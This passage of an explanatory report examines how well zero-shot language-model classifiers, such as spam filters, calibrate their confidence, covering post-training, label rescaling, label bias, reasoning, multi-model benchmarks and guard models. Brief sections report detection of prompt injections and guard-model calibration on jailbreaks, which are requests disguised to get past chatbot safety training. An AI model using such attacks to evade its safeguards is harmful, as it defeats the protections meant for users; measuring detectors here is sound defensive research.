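| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) rose for every model, by 0.158 on average, and tuning accounted for 0.131 of that. Accuracy also rose, by about five percentage points, even though the tuned models' confidence scores became worse estimates of their chance of being right.

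Asking the tuned models for a written percentage did not avoid the problem. When they rated each of the four options separately in the chat format, their ECE was between 0.41 and 0.71. A model that gave every option 100% would have an ECE of 0.75, because only one option in four is right.

Part of the excess confidence depended on who appeared to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's turn, then asked the model how confident it was in that answer. Average confidence was higher for answers in the model's turn, by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with written percentages and 27 with verbal grades. The effect varied widely, and for Llama 3.1 70B the written percentages and verbal grades rose by less than three points. A spam filter that uses P(True) may therefore get less inflated scores if the second prompt attributes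 the label to someone else, as Cook and Song's prompt did.

These comparisons cover all of post-training, so they can't show which stage causes the overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised instruction tuning, and one with DPO as well. The supervised version, whose training still minimises log loss, stayed fairly well calibrated, but the DPO version was clearly miscalibrated. In more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on open-ended questions, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size, while tuned models were typically overconfident. However, every prompt contained five worked examples, so these were not zero-shot tests.

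Xie and colleagues gave a tuned Qwen3 4B further training in three ways, each with the same data. The table gives averages over seven tasks, four of them classification or multiple choice. AUROC here measures how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
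| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The original model was severely overconfident. On yes/no questions about short passages, it was right 84.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.149, barely below the 0.156 it would have had with 100% confidence in every answer. Supervised tuning removed most of the calibration error, which fits the theory, but the tuning used labelled examples of the tested tasks, so the tuned model was no longer a zero-shot classifier.

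ECE fell after both reinforcement learning and DPO, so the experiment does not show that either makes it worse. The original model had already been through reinforcement learning, which may have removed most of its calibration. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. That is plausible for reinforcement learning, where the error rate fell by 2.4 points and ECE by 2.8. It doesn't fully explain the DPO result, where the error rate fell by 3.1 points and ECE by 4.6.

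Overconfidence also varies between models. GLM-4 9B, which Xie and colleagues tested without further training, had an ECE of only 0.016 to 0.086 on the four classification and multiple-choice tasks, although it was wrong on 12% to 18% of the questions.

### Rescaling over the permitted labels

For the parcel message, the model gave 0.62 to "spam", 0.02 to "legitimate" and 0.36 to other tokens. Rescaling the two labels turned 0.62 into 0.97. Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026), in *The Silent Vote*, argue that this step causes overconfidence because some of the discarded probability belongs to synonyms of the labels. Their alternative, Semantic Softmax, starts from the 50 most probable tokens in the whole vocabulary. Each token v counts towards a label according to how similar their vectors in the model are, with similarity measured by the cosine of the angle between them:

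w(v, l) = max(0, cos(v, l) − 0.8)

P(l) = Σᵥ P(v) w(v, l) / Σₗ′ Σᵥ P(v) w(v, l′)

Here l is the label being scored, and l′ runs over all the permitted labels. A label has a cosine of 1 with itself and so a weight of 0.2. A synonym with a cosine of 0.9 has a weight of 0.1, and a token with a cosine below 0.8 has a weight of 0.

Suppose the missing 0.36 consists of 0.16 for "scam" and 0.20 for "safe". "Scam" has a cosine of 0.9 with "spam", "safe" has a cosine of 0.9 with "legitimate", and each has a cosine below 0.8 with the other label. The total for spam is 0.62 × 0.2 + 0.16 × 0.1 = 0.140, and the total for legitimate is 0.02 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.024. P(spam) is then 0.140 / 0.164 = 0.85 instead of 0.97.

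The score falls because the discarded tokens favoured "legitimate" more strongly than the permitted labels did. If all 0.36 had gone to "scam", the new formula would have raised P(spam) slightly, to 0.98. Rescaling therefore inflates confidence only if the discarded probability supports the chosen label less strongly than the remaining probability does.

Badhe and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen 3 1.7B and Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. On the more ambiguous comments in Civil Comments, their method had these effects:

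| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.482 → 0.108 | 0.571 → 0.517 | 0.784 → 0.882 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.395 → 0.092 | 0.542 → 0.498 | 0.812 → 0.835 |

On GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments with 28 emotion labels, Qwen's ECE fell from 0.574 to about 0.07.

The Brier scores are less impressive. On a yes/no question, always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25, or 0.50 if the score adds up the errors for both labels. If toxicity was a yes/no question here, the corrected probabilities still scored about as poorly as always answering 0.5, or worse.

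The drop in ECE also does not prove that discarded synonyms were the cause, because the formula lets one label count towards another if their vectors are similar. If "spam" and "legitimate" had a cosine of 0.9 with each other, a message with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 would get a P(spam) of about 0.66, even though other tokens held no probability to recover. Such blending would reduce the ECE of any badly overconfident model. A direct test would measure how much probability the rescaling discards and whether that amount predicts overconfidence, but the main text gives no such figure.

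Deußer and colleagues measured the share of probability that two other open-weight models put on the permitted answer codes. On the questions they used to compare these models with Jev, the median share was 0.997 for Qwen 3.8 27B and 1.000 for Gemma 4 E4B. For 99% of questions, the share was at least 0.93. Rescaling divides a label's probability by this share, so a rescaled confidence of 0.97 corresponds to an original probability of 0.967 at Qwen's median share and 0.90 at a share of 0.93. Rescaling therefore can't explain a large calibration error in these models.

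The prompts probably account for part of the difference. Deußer and colleagues told the models to reply only with a code such as "A" or "Yes". Unlike a letter, an emotion label such as "joy" has many synonyms. Model size may matter too, although Gemma 4 E4B is also fairly small.

Xie and colleagues provide further evidence against rescaling as a main cause of overconfidence. Across the models they tested, ECE was similar with and without rescaling. Yet rescaling Gemma 3 4B's scores raised the average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones from 0.538 to 0.748, which could happen only if a lot of probability had gone to tokens other than the labels. Users can check for this problem by testing whether the label probabilities add up to nearly 1 before rescaling.

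### Label bias

A model may favour one label before it has read the message, because of the label's wording or its position in the list of options. The small phishing detectors of Lin and colleagues had such a bias. A simple way to describe such a bias is as a factor b that multiplies the odds of spam:

odds with bias = b × odds without bias

The table shows the effect of a fourfold bias in either direction on invented messages.

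| P(spam) without bias | Bias towards "spam" (b = 4) | Bias towards "legitimate" (b = ¼) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.83 |

If the unbiased probabilities are calibrated, a bias towards "spam" makes the filter overconfident when it chooses that label. It labels the messages in the second row as spam with confidence 0.63, but only 30% of them are spam. The same bias makes the filter underconfident about clearly legitimate mail. In the first row, its confidence in "legitimate" falls from 0.95 to 0.83, although that label is still right 95% of the time. Whether label bias causes overconfidence overall therefore depends on the mix of messages.

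The bias does not change the order of the messages, so the AUROC for separating spam from legitimate mail stays the same. The bias is therefore easy to miss in papers that report only AUROC, and fairly easy to correct once someone has estimated b.

Swapping the options reveals a model's bias towards one position. If the model favours option A by a factor of four and the message is equally likely to be spam or not, P(spam) is 0.80 when spam is option A and 0.20 when it is option B.

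Two results from Deußer and colleagues fit this pattern but don't prove it. Jev judged whether 116 texts contained a prompt injection, an attempt to slip instructions into a model's input. At a cutoff of 0.5, it flagged half of the attacks and no harmless texts, but its AUROC for separating the two was 0.982. It therefore ranked the texts very well but gave attacks probabilities that were too low, as a bias towards "no" would produce. Qwen 3.8 27B, tested on clauses in German consumer contracts, never gave a probability above 0.5 that a clause was void. But only 4.9% of the clauses were void, so an unbiased model that had trouble telling them from valid ones might also have stayed below 0.5.

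### Consistency mistaken for correctness

A model can assign as high a probability to a wrong label as to a correct one. If it has learned that urgent notices from banks are phishing, it may give P(spam) = 0.97 to every genuine security alert and be wrong each time. Anyone without the correct labels could mistake these high probabilities for a sign of accuracy.

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) tested whether training can teach models to recognise such errors. The study used ten small open-weight models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model had to predict the probability it would give to the right option. The test questions came from different topics than the training questions.

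Before training, the models' written estimates correlated at only 0.04 with that probability. After training, estimates read from the models' internal activations correlated at 0.73. Training may not explain the whole improvement, because the two sets of estimates were obtained in different ways.

The better estimates still failed on confident errors. Yax and colleagues compared them with the consistency of the answers. With H for the entropy over M options,

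consistency = 1 − H / log M

For the bank alerts, the model gives the right label a probability of only 0.03, but its consistency is 0.81. In the experiment, Qwen 3.5 9B's estimates on medical questions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with the probability of the right option (0.81). The estimates were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong answer. They also never fell below 25%, the level of random guessing among four options, although the right option's probability was often lower.

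The result for arithmetic was the opposite. The same model's estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the probability of the right option and 0.84 with consistency. The arithmetic test problems were very similar to the training problems, so the model could learn how well it did on that kind of question. When models trained on arithmetic had to predict their accuracy on science or medicine, their estimates again followed consistency. This tendency was stronger for questions that differed more from the training questions.

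A zero-shot filter has no labelled messages to learn from, so it can't learn where it tends to fail, much like the models on unfamiliar topics. The experiment tested only small models that answered factual questions without reasoning, and larger ones may do better. But the problem is built into label probabilities, entropy and the share of repeated samples that agree, because all three measure how concentrated the answers are.

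A classifier is overconfident when its labels are wrong more often than its confidence scores imply. Some confident errors are expected, since 3% of labels should be wrong at a confidence of 0.97. A user can't detect overconfidence by asking the same question again, because the model may repeat the same wrong answer. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an example from models that refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it word by word. More concentrated answers were more likely to be right, but in 78 cases, or 4.9% of the sample, the answer was highly concentrated and wrong. In 77 of these, all 20 runs gave the same wrong answer.

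### Reasoning before the label

When a model reasons before it gives a label, the label's probability depends on the reasoning text r as well as on the message. The model's overall probability of answering "spam" is an average over all the reasoning it might write:

P(spam | message) = Σᵣ P(r | message) × P(spam | message, r)

Suppose the model's reasoning concludes that the message is spam 70% of the time and legitimate 30% of the time, and the model then gives a probability of 0.99 to the label it argued for. The overall probability of "spam" is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.70, but a user who runs the prompt once sees a confidence of 0.99 in one label or the other. That score mostly measures whether the label follows from the reasoning, which may be wrong.

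In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested this on two binary tasks that resemble spam filtering: detecting unsafe text and detecting answers that a source does not support. They stopped the reasoning after each token and read the label probabilities. In one case, the probability the model gave to a harmless text being unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. The average probability across all false alarms also rose steadily.

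Reasoning generally made the labels more accurate, but it also led to extreme scores for harmless texts more often. In the safety test, at a cutoff that allowed at most 1% false alarms, the open-weight reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 30.6% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 16.8% with it. There were exceptions, such as questions about Covid research, where reasoning raised the share of unsupported answers the model caught at this cutoff from 26.6% to 70.6%. These figures measure ranking among the highest scores, so they show harmful overconfidence in some errors but not the overall calibration error.

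*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) measured expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU using token probabilities. The last two columns cover only questions on which a model chose the same option with and without reasoning.

| Model | Direct answer | After reasoning | Same option, direct | Same option, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
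| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

With reasoning, confidence rose for all seven models, and it rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. ECE over all questions still fell for the two OpenAI models. On questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, accuracy could not change, and ECE rose for every model. Reasoning can therefore improve a model's overall calibration by correcting mistakes while making it too confident in the answers it would have given anyway.

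Models' written confidence is often better calibrated when they reason. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared reasoning models with ordinary tuned models built on the same base, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On trivia questions, a reasoning version of Qwen 2.5 32B had an ECE of 0.042, against 0.129 for the ordinary version, with almost the same accuracy. The reasoning models often considered alternatives and backtracked, and their confidence became more accurate as they did. Most of the comparisons are between separately trained models, so training may explain some of the gain. The exception is Qwen3 32B, whose reasoning can be switched on and off, but its published figures with reasoning are all identical to QwQ's, which suggests a copying error.

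Chegini and colleagues found the same contrast within a single model, QwQ-32B. Reasoning raised the share of unsafe texts the model caught at the 1% limit from 10.0% to 15.5% when it used written confidence, but lowered the share when it used token probabilities. Token probabilities without reasoning were still the best of the four combinations.

More reasoning does not always improve the calibration of written confidence either. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Larger reasoning budgets made the models more overconfident. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar effect in small models on questions designed to mislead them, but presents it as an observation, not a general law.

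Repeated sampling can instead produce underconfident scores. In the example above, enough runs would recover the 70%, because each run writes new reasoning. But 70% is how often the model reaches that label, and the label may be right more often than that. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason through each school mathematics problem 50 times, the most common answer was almost always right even though many runs disagreed with it, so the models were underconfident. Tuned models were also underconfident on these problems, but overconfident on harder ones.

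Reinforcement learning may also change when a model's confidence becomes informative. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained versions of Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence before reasoning was worse than chance at predicting which problems it would solve, with an AUROC of 0.32. But its confidence in finished solutions was useful. Voting among only the most confident tenth of them raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%.

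These results favour turning reasoning off in a filter that uses token probabilities, at least when false alarms do serious harm. Users of GPT-6 Astra don't have that choice, and the evidence that reasoning improves written confidence comes from much older and smaller models.

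## How calibration varies across tasks and models

Good calibration on one task is weak evidence that the same model will be well calibrated on another. When Deußer and colleagues tested the commercial classifier Jev in September 2026, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.003 for identifying languages and 0.279 for naming the emotion in a short text. Calibration also varies widely between models on the same task, and the more accurate model is not always better calibrated.

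### One benchmark and three models

Deußer and colleagues tested Jev 1.13.0, Qwen 3.8 27B and Gemma 4 E4B on 37 public datasets covering sentiment, topics, customer requests, reading comprehension, exam questions, moderation and legal text. They wrote one template per dataset, tried it on 20 other examples and left it unchanged. All three models received identical requests, with no worked examples. For the two open-weight models, Qwen and Gemma, they turned reasoning off and read the probabilities of the permitted answers. Jev scored higher than Qwen on 27 datasets and higher than Gemma on all 37.

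ECE here uses 15 bins. It is calculated from the model's confidence in its chosen option for multiple-choice questions and from P(yes) for yes/no questions, so figures for the two kinds of question are not directly comparable.

### Multiple-choice questions

Across 279,925 answers pooled from 22 datasets, ECE was 0.028 for Jev, 0.063 for Qwen and 0.208 for Gemma. Gemma's average confidence was 0.936, but its accuracy was only 0.728. This difference equals its ECE, so Gemma was overconfident at nearly every confidence level.

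Three large datasets supply 63% of the pooled answers, and Jev is well calibrated on all three. Its average ECE is 0.061 when every multiple-choice dataset counts equally. When the yes/no datasets are included, the averages are 0.074 for Jev, 0.075 for Qwen and 0.184 for Gemma. Jev's pooled ECE is lower than Qwen's mainly because of large multilingual datasets.

The table shows ten of the 22 datasets. The last column divides Jev's ECE by its error rate.

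| Dataset | Jev's accuracy | ECE, Jev | ECE, Qwen | ECE, Gemma | Jev's ECE / error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.965 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.039 | 0.54 |
| CLINC150 (user requests) | 0.895 | 0.025 | 0.037 | 0.243 | 0.24 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.885 | 0.077 | 0.081 | 0.122 | 0.67 |
| Belebele (reading, 122 languages) | 0.867 | 0.015 | 0.081 | 0.245 | 0.11 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 0.839 | 0.014 | 0.032 | 0.286 | 0.09 |
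| Banking77 (bank customers' requests) | 0.797 | 0.087 | 0.094 | 0.267 | 0.43 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 0.787 | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.288 | 0.61 |
| ANLI (adversarial entailment) | 0.739 | 0.102 | 0.092 | 0.417 | 0.39 |
| AfriXNLI (entailment, mostly African languages) | 0.640 | 0.165 | 0.142 | 0.390 | 0.46 |
| Emotion (short texts) | 0.585 | 0.279 | 0.249 | 0.401 | 0.67 |

Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets. Its calibration tended to be worse on datasets where it was less accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between accuracy and ECE.

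This correlation is partly arithmetic. If a model is overconfident throughout, its ECE cannot exceed its error rate, because confidence can't go above 1. On science questions from the ARC dataset, where Jev was right 98.8% of the time, overconfidence could add at most 0.012 to its ECE. The last column of the table adjusts for this limit, and the pattern there is much weaker. Relative to its error rate, Jev was as overconfident on AG News as on Emotion, although it was far more accurate on AG News. On C-Eval, Jev was less accurate than on AG News, but its ECE was less than a fifth as large.

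Difficulty itself seems to affect calibration. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the difficulty of one task by changing how close an answer had to be to the truth, and models became more overconfident as the margin narrowed. A user who expects a zero-shot classifier to struggle with a task should therefore expect its confidence to be too high, though they can't tell by how much from accuracy alone.

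Some of the apparent overconfidence may be due to the data. The labels in the Emotion dataset come from hashtags, and Deußer and colleagues call them noisy. If someone writes a sad message and adds a cheerful hashtag, a model that confidently answers "sadness" gets marked wrong.

A model can also look better calibrated than it is if its training data included the test questions. Jev had an ECE of only 0.025 on MMLU, the exam questions used in the comparisons of base and tuned models. But it was more accurate on the calculation-heavy subjects (94.3%) than on the others (91.3%), which is odd for a model that answers without any working. Qwen and Gemma were both less accurate on the calculation-heavy subjects. Deußer and colleagues consider it most plausible that Jev's training data included MMLU questions, though they could not confirm this. A memorised answer tends to be confident and right,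 so memorisation would improve calibration on the benchmark but not on new questions.

### Why one model can lean both ways

On yes/no questions, Jev's probabilities were slightly too low in one setting and far too high in another.

| Setting | Jev's average P(yes) | True share of yes | ECE, Jev | ECE, Qwen | ECE, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single yes/no questions (8 datasets) | 0.465 | 0.518 | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
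| Many labels, one yes/no question each | 0.209 | 0.041 | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |

The second setting includes GoEmotions, where each request contains a separate question for each of 28 emotions in the same comment. At the averages in the table, a comment would have about one true label out of 28, but Jev's probabilities would add up to nearly six. Jev answers each question in isolation, so its probability for "joy" can't reflect a high probability for "amusement" or the fact that most comments express only one or two emotions.

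A hypothetical model shows how the direction of the error can change. If its average P(yes) is 0.3 on every set of questions, that average is too low when half the answers are yes and too high when 4% are. Jev did better, because its average fell when yes became rarer, but it did not fall nearly enough. From the first setting to the second, the true share of yes answers fell by a factor of 12.6, while Jev's average fell by a factor of only 2.2.

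Rarity also seems to matter more than the number of questions in a request. Only 4.9% of the German contract clauses from the previous section are void, and Jev's ECE on them was 0.264 even though each request contained only one question. Probabilities that were too low can explain at most 0.049 of that, because that is the share of void clauses. Jev's average P(yes) must therefore have been at least 0.21, more than four times the true share. This is the base-rate problem from the first section, and it will affect a spam filter in any inbox where spam is rare.

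The pooled ECE of 0.052 for single questions understates these errors because probabilities that were too high on some datasets offset others that were too low. The average of the datasets' own ECEs, weighted by size, is about 0.09. More than half of the answers come from LLM-AggreFact, in which the model judges whether a document supports a claim, and Jev's ECE there was 0.128.

### Good ranking with a badly placed cutoff

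The prompt-injection test from the previous section shows how a bias toward low scores affects decisions. At a cutoff of 0.5, Jev flagged only 30 of 60 attacks and none of the 56 harmless texts, even though its scores separated the two groups well (AUROC 0.982).

Jev gave the attacks it missed scores below 0.5, but it still usually scored them higher than harmless texts. All 30 attacks it caught scored higher than every harmless text, so any pair in the wrong order must involve a missed attack. The AUROC implies that about 60 of the 3,360 possible pairs of an attack and a harmless text were in the wrong order. The missed attacks therefore outranked harmless texts in about 96% of comparisons. A lower cutoff would catch many of them but cause a few false alarms.

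Jev's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was also low on the German contract clauses, at 0.204 with a cutoff of 0.5. Deußer and colleagues tuned the cutoff on other clauses, but the result did not improve. Moving a cutoff helps only if the scores rank the clauses well, and Jev's AUROC for separating void from valid clauses was 0.784. The exact figures from the injection test are also uncertain because it had only 116 texts.

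### Accuracy on the most confident half

Confidence scores that are too high can still be used to find the answers that need checking. Deußer and colleagues ranked Jev's answers by confidence and measured accuracy on the top 80% and the top 50%. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of all mistakes that fell in the less confident half, which would be 50% if the ranking were random.

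| Dataset | All answers | Top 80% | Top 50% | Share of mistakes in the other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 86.7% | 95.5% | 98.7% | 95% |
| SIB-200 (topics, 205 languages) | 81.5% | 91.5% | 98.2% | 95% |
| Banking77 | 79.7% | 88.8% | 96.3% | 91% |
| IMDB | 96.5% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 90% |
| ANLI | 73.9% | 80.0% | 86.9% | 75% |
| AfriXNLI | 64.0% | 68.6% | 76.9% | 68% |
| Emotion | 58.5% | 64.2% | 73.3% | 68% |

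Withholding the less confident half of Jev's answers works best on tasks where Jev was already fairly accurate. If a bank let Jev route only the half of customer requests it was most confident about, Jev would misroute about 4% of them, compared with 20% if it routed every request. On Emotion, more than a quarter of the answers in the more confident half were wrong. On the film reviews, withholding the least confident 20% of answers removed most of the mistakes. Withholding another 30% did not raise accuracy further, because the remaining mistakes had very high confidence.

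Qwen's confidence scores were about as useful for identifying mistakes. Its accuracy on the half of its answers with the highest confidence was 94.5% on Banking77 and 88.0% on ANLI. Gemma's accuracy on ANLI rose only from 53.9% over all answers to 63.2% on the most confident half, so its scores were both too high and worse at identifying mistakes.

### When the model must work out consequences

Deußer and colleagues also had the three models play text-based games, choosing one permitted action at each step. Jev's confidence was informative in Blackjack, where the best action follows from the visible cards. It chose the best action in 99.9% of the 3,167 decisions where its confidence was at least 0.9.

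Jev was well calibrated on ordinary multiple-choice questions but not on FrozenLake. In this game, a player crosses slippery ice and may slide sideways into a hole, so the best move is often away from the goal. Jev chose a best move only 29.9% of the time, and its average confidence was 0.70 when it was right and 0.69 when it was wrong.

These scores changed a lot with the wording of the request. In a test on 500 fixed positions, the researchers added an instruction to prefer moves that could not end in a hole. ECE fell from 0.398 to 0.170, but accuracy rose only from 32% to 37%. Jev had mostly become less confident, and its confidence still did not separate good moves from bad ones. When each option listed where the move could end, accuracy rose to 62% and ECE fell to 0.084. A lower ECE after a prompt change may therefore mean that the model has become better at the task, or only that it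 has become less confident.

### GPT, Claude and Gemini

*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) provides the best evidence on recent commercial models. In September 2026, it compared Jev with 19 language models on 18 zero-shot classification tasks, such as judging the politeness, humour or political stance of a text. None of the language models' interfaces returned usable token probabilities, so the models wrote a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer. The table gives medians over 15 tasks because the other three were a pilot.

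| Model | ECE | Share of answers at 0.9 or above | Accuracy on those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 25.9% | 86.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19.2% | 95.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 9.5% | 94.2% |
| Jev 1.13 | 0.157 | 37.6% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.167 | 19.1% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 74.2% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.216 | 62.8% | 73.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.233 | 71.0% | 73.7% |
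| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76.3% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86.2% | 63.7% |

Accuracy does not explain how the models rank on calibration. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best classification score of any model, averaged equally over classes, but almost three times the ECE of Claude Opus 5. The larger Claude models gave high confidence to far fewer answers, and those answers were usually right. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of 0.9 or more to three quarters of its answers and was wrong on about a quarter of those.

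Some of the gap may come from the set-up, since the OpenAI and Gemini models ran with low reasoning effort and the Claude models ran at temperature zero. The ranking also depends slightly on the choice of bins. With bins that each held the same number of answers, Sonnet 5 fell slightly behind Jev, but Opus 5 stayed ahead.

A similar contrast appears in question answering. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find. Older Gemini models did much worse on one classification task. *Automated Analysis of Sustainability Reports* (2025) found an ECE of 0.600 for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a short prompt, and 0.684 when the prompt included a company's whole report. A search found no calibration measurements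 on classification for the GPT-6 models, or for Claude and Gemini models newer than those in the table.

Ibrahim and Zaki's results also show how much Jev's calibration depends on the task. Its median ECE was 0.157, compared with 0.028 on the multiple-choice datasets of Deußer and colleagues. The social-science tasks were harder, with a median accuracy of 61% instead of about 87%. The worst case was classifying empathy in conversations between people offering each other support, where Jev's ECE was 0.538. It gave 78% of these texts a confidence of at least 0.9 but classified only 38% of those high-confidence texts correctly, barely above its 37% accuracy on all the texts.

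Ibrahim and Zaki expected Jev to be unusually badly calibrated when identifying features of Indian English, because models often do poorly on dialects. Instead, its ECE was 0.063, the lowest of the 22 models in the main comparison, and the next lowest was 0.181. If the researchers could not predict which tasks would have poor calibration, a user is unlikely to do so from a task description. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend checking confidence on a small labelled sample for each task.

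Open-weight language models vary even more. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 of them on sorting user requests by intent, using an approximate measure of confidence taken from the generated text. Among the models that were right more than half the time, the tuned Qwen 2.5 7B had the lowest ECE, 0.066. The tuned SmolLM2 1.7B had the highest of all 41, 0.768, which an overconfident model can reach only if it is wrong on most texts. Tuning raised ECE in five of eight comparable pairs of base and tuned models and lowered it in three. For Qwen 2.5 7B, ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.066, so post-training does not worsen calibration for every model and task, although it did on exam questions.

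### Entailment classifiers

There is little evidence on whether BERT-based entailment classifiers are calibrated in zero-shot use. A search found one relevant measurement, in the comparison by Ibrahim and Zaki. An entailment classifier with 0.4 billion parameters, probably from the BERT family, had a median ECE of 0.204. This was worse than Jev but better than the GPT-5.6 models. The classifier almost never returned a confidence above 0.9, so extreme scores can't explain its poor calibration. The median ECE does not measure whether its more moderate scores were too high or too low.

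*Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020) measured calibration on entailment itself, using BERT trained on sentence pairs that people had marked for entailment. On new pairs from the same collection, BERT was right 90.0% of the time and had an ECE of 0.025. On pairs from other kinds of text, accuracy fell to 73.5% and ECE rose to 0.070. Both ECEs are low by the standards of this section, and each was about a quarter of the error rate.

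Zero-shot classification is harder for the model than an entailment test, because "this message is spam" does not follow from a message about a parcel as directly as "a man is outdoors" follows from "a man is walking his dog in the park". Aarab found that entailment classifiers with better rankings on entailment tests also assigned labels more accurately, so the skill partly carries over. That result covers accuracy and ranking, not calibration, so it doesn't establish that an entailment-based spam filter would have an ECE of 0.025. That would have to be measured.

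### Guard models

Guard models screen users' messages to a chatbot and its replies. Developers fine-tune them on labelled safety data, so they are not strictly zero-shot classifiers. But their task resembles spam filtering, and their scores, like those of zero-shot classifiers, come from the token probabilities of two labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe". *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, preprint, October 2024) tested nine open-weight guard models on 12 benchmarks.

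Six of the nine models were overconfident: three versions of Llama Guard, WildGuard and two HarmBench classifiers. The two Aegis models and MD-Judge were not. Average ECE on chatbots' replies ranged from 0.114 for MD-Judge to 0.280 for one HarmBench classifier. Only six of the models can also judge users' messages, and the table shows their ECE on ordinary benchmarks and on jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past a chatbot's safety training.

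| Guard model | Ordinary benchmarks (average) | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.285 | 0.693 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.229 | 0.596 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.462 |
| Aegis Defensive | 0.227 | 0.404 |
| Aegis Permissive | 0.220 | 0.544 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.349 |

Jailbreaks raised the average ECE on requests from 0.21 to 0.51. On replies to the same attacks, the nine models averaged 0.20, about the same as on ordinary replies. Liu and colleagues suggest that attacks change the wording of requests more than that of replies. Spammers also disguise their messages, so a filter's ECE may be higher on new spam than on an old spam collection.

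WildGuard's F1 score and ECE under attack are hard to reconcile. An F1 score of 92.8% means it misjudged at most 13.4% of the messages, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.134 of its ECE of 0.349. Either most of the calibration error came from underconfidence, which does not fit the model's behaviour elsewhere, or one of the two figures is wrong.

The mix of harmful and harmless texts also mattered. Llama Guard had an ECE of 0.090 on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where most messages are harmless, and 0.681 on a HarmBench set that contains only harmful requests. WildGuard showed the reverse, with 0.338 and 0.063. These results would fit a tendency for Llama Guard to label doubtful messages safe and for WildGuard to label them unsafe. Differences in what each model and dataset counts as harmful may also contribute.

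Calibration also varied with the chatbot that wrote the reply. Llama Guard's ECE was 0.105 on replies by Llama 2 and 0.494 on replies by Solar, although with only 69 and 45 replies, chance could explain some of the gap. To see what the scores depended on, Liu and colleagues replaced the replies with a single space and asked the three Llama Guard models whether the reply was safe. The average probability of "safe" was 62% to 63% after harmless requests and 16% to 29% after harmful ones. A blank reply is harmless in either case, so the models' confidence in their verdict on the reply depended partly on the request.

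## Calibration on spam and phishing messages

Zero-shot classifiers can be badly overconfident about phishing, but the evidence does not show that they are generally overconfident about spam. In a test on text messages, one model was close to calibrated, another was probably overconfident, and a third was often underconfident. In a test on phishing emails, four models had expected calibration errors (ECE) from 0.159 to 0.218. Both tests date from autumn 2026. Most other studies of spam and phishing recorded only labels, so they can't show whether the models' confidence matched their error rates.

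### Three models on the same text messages

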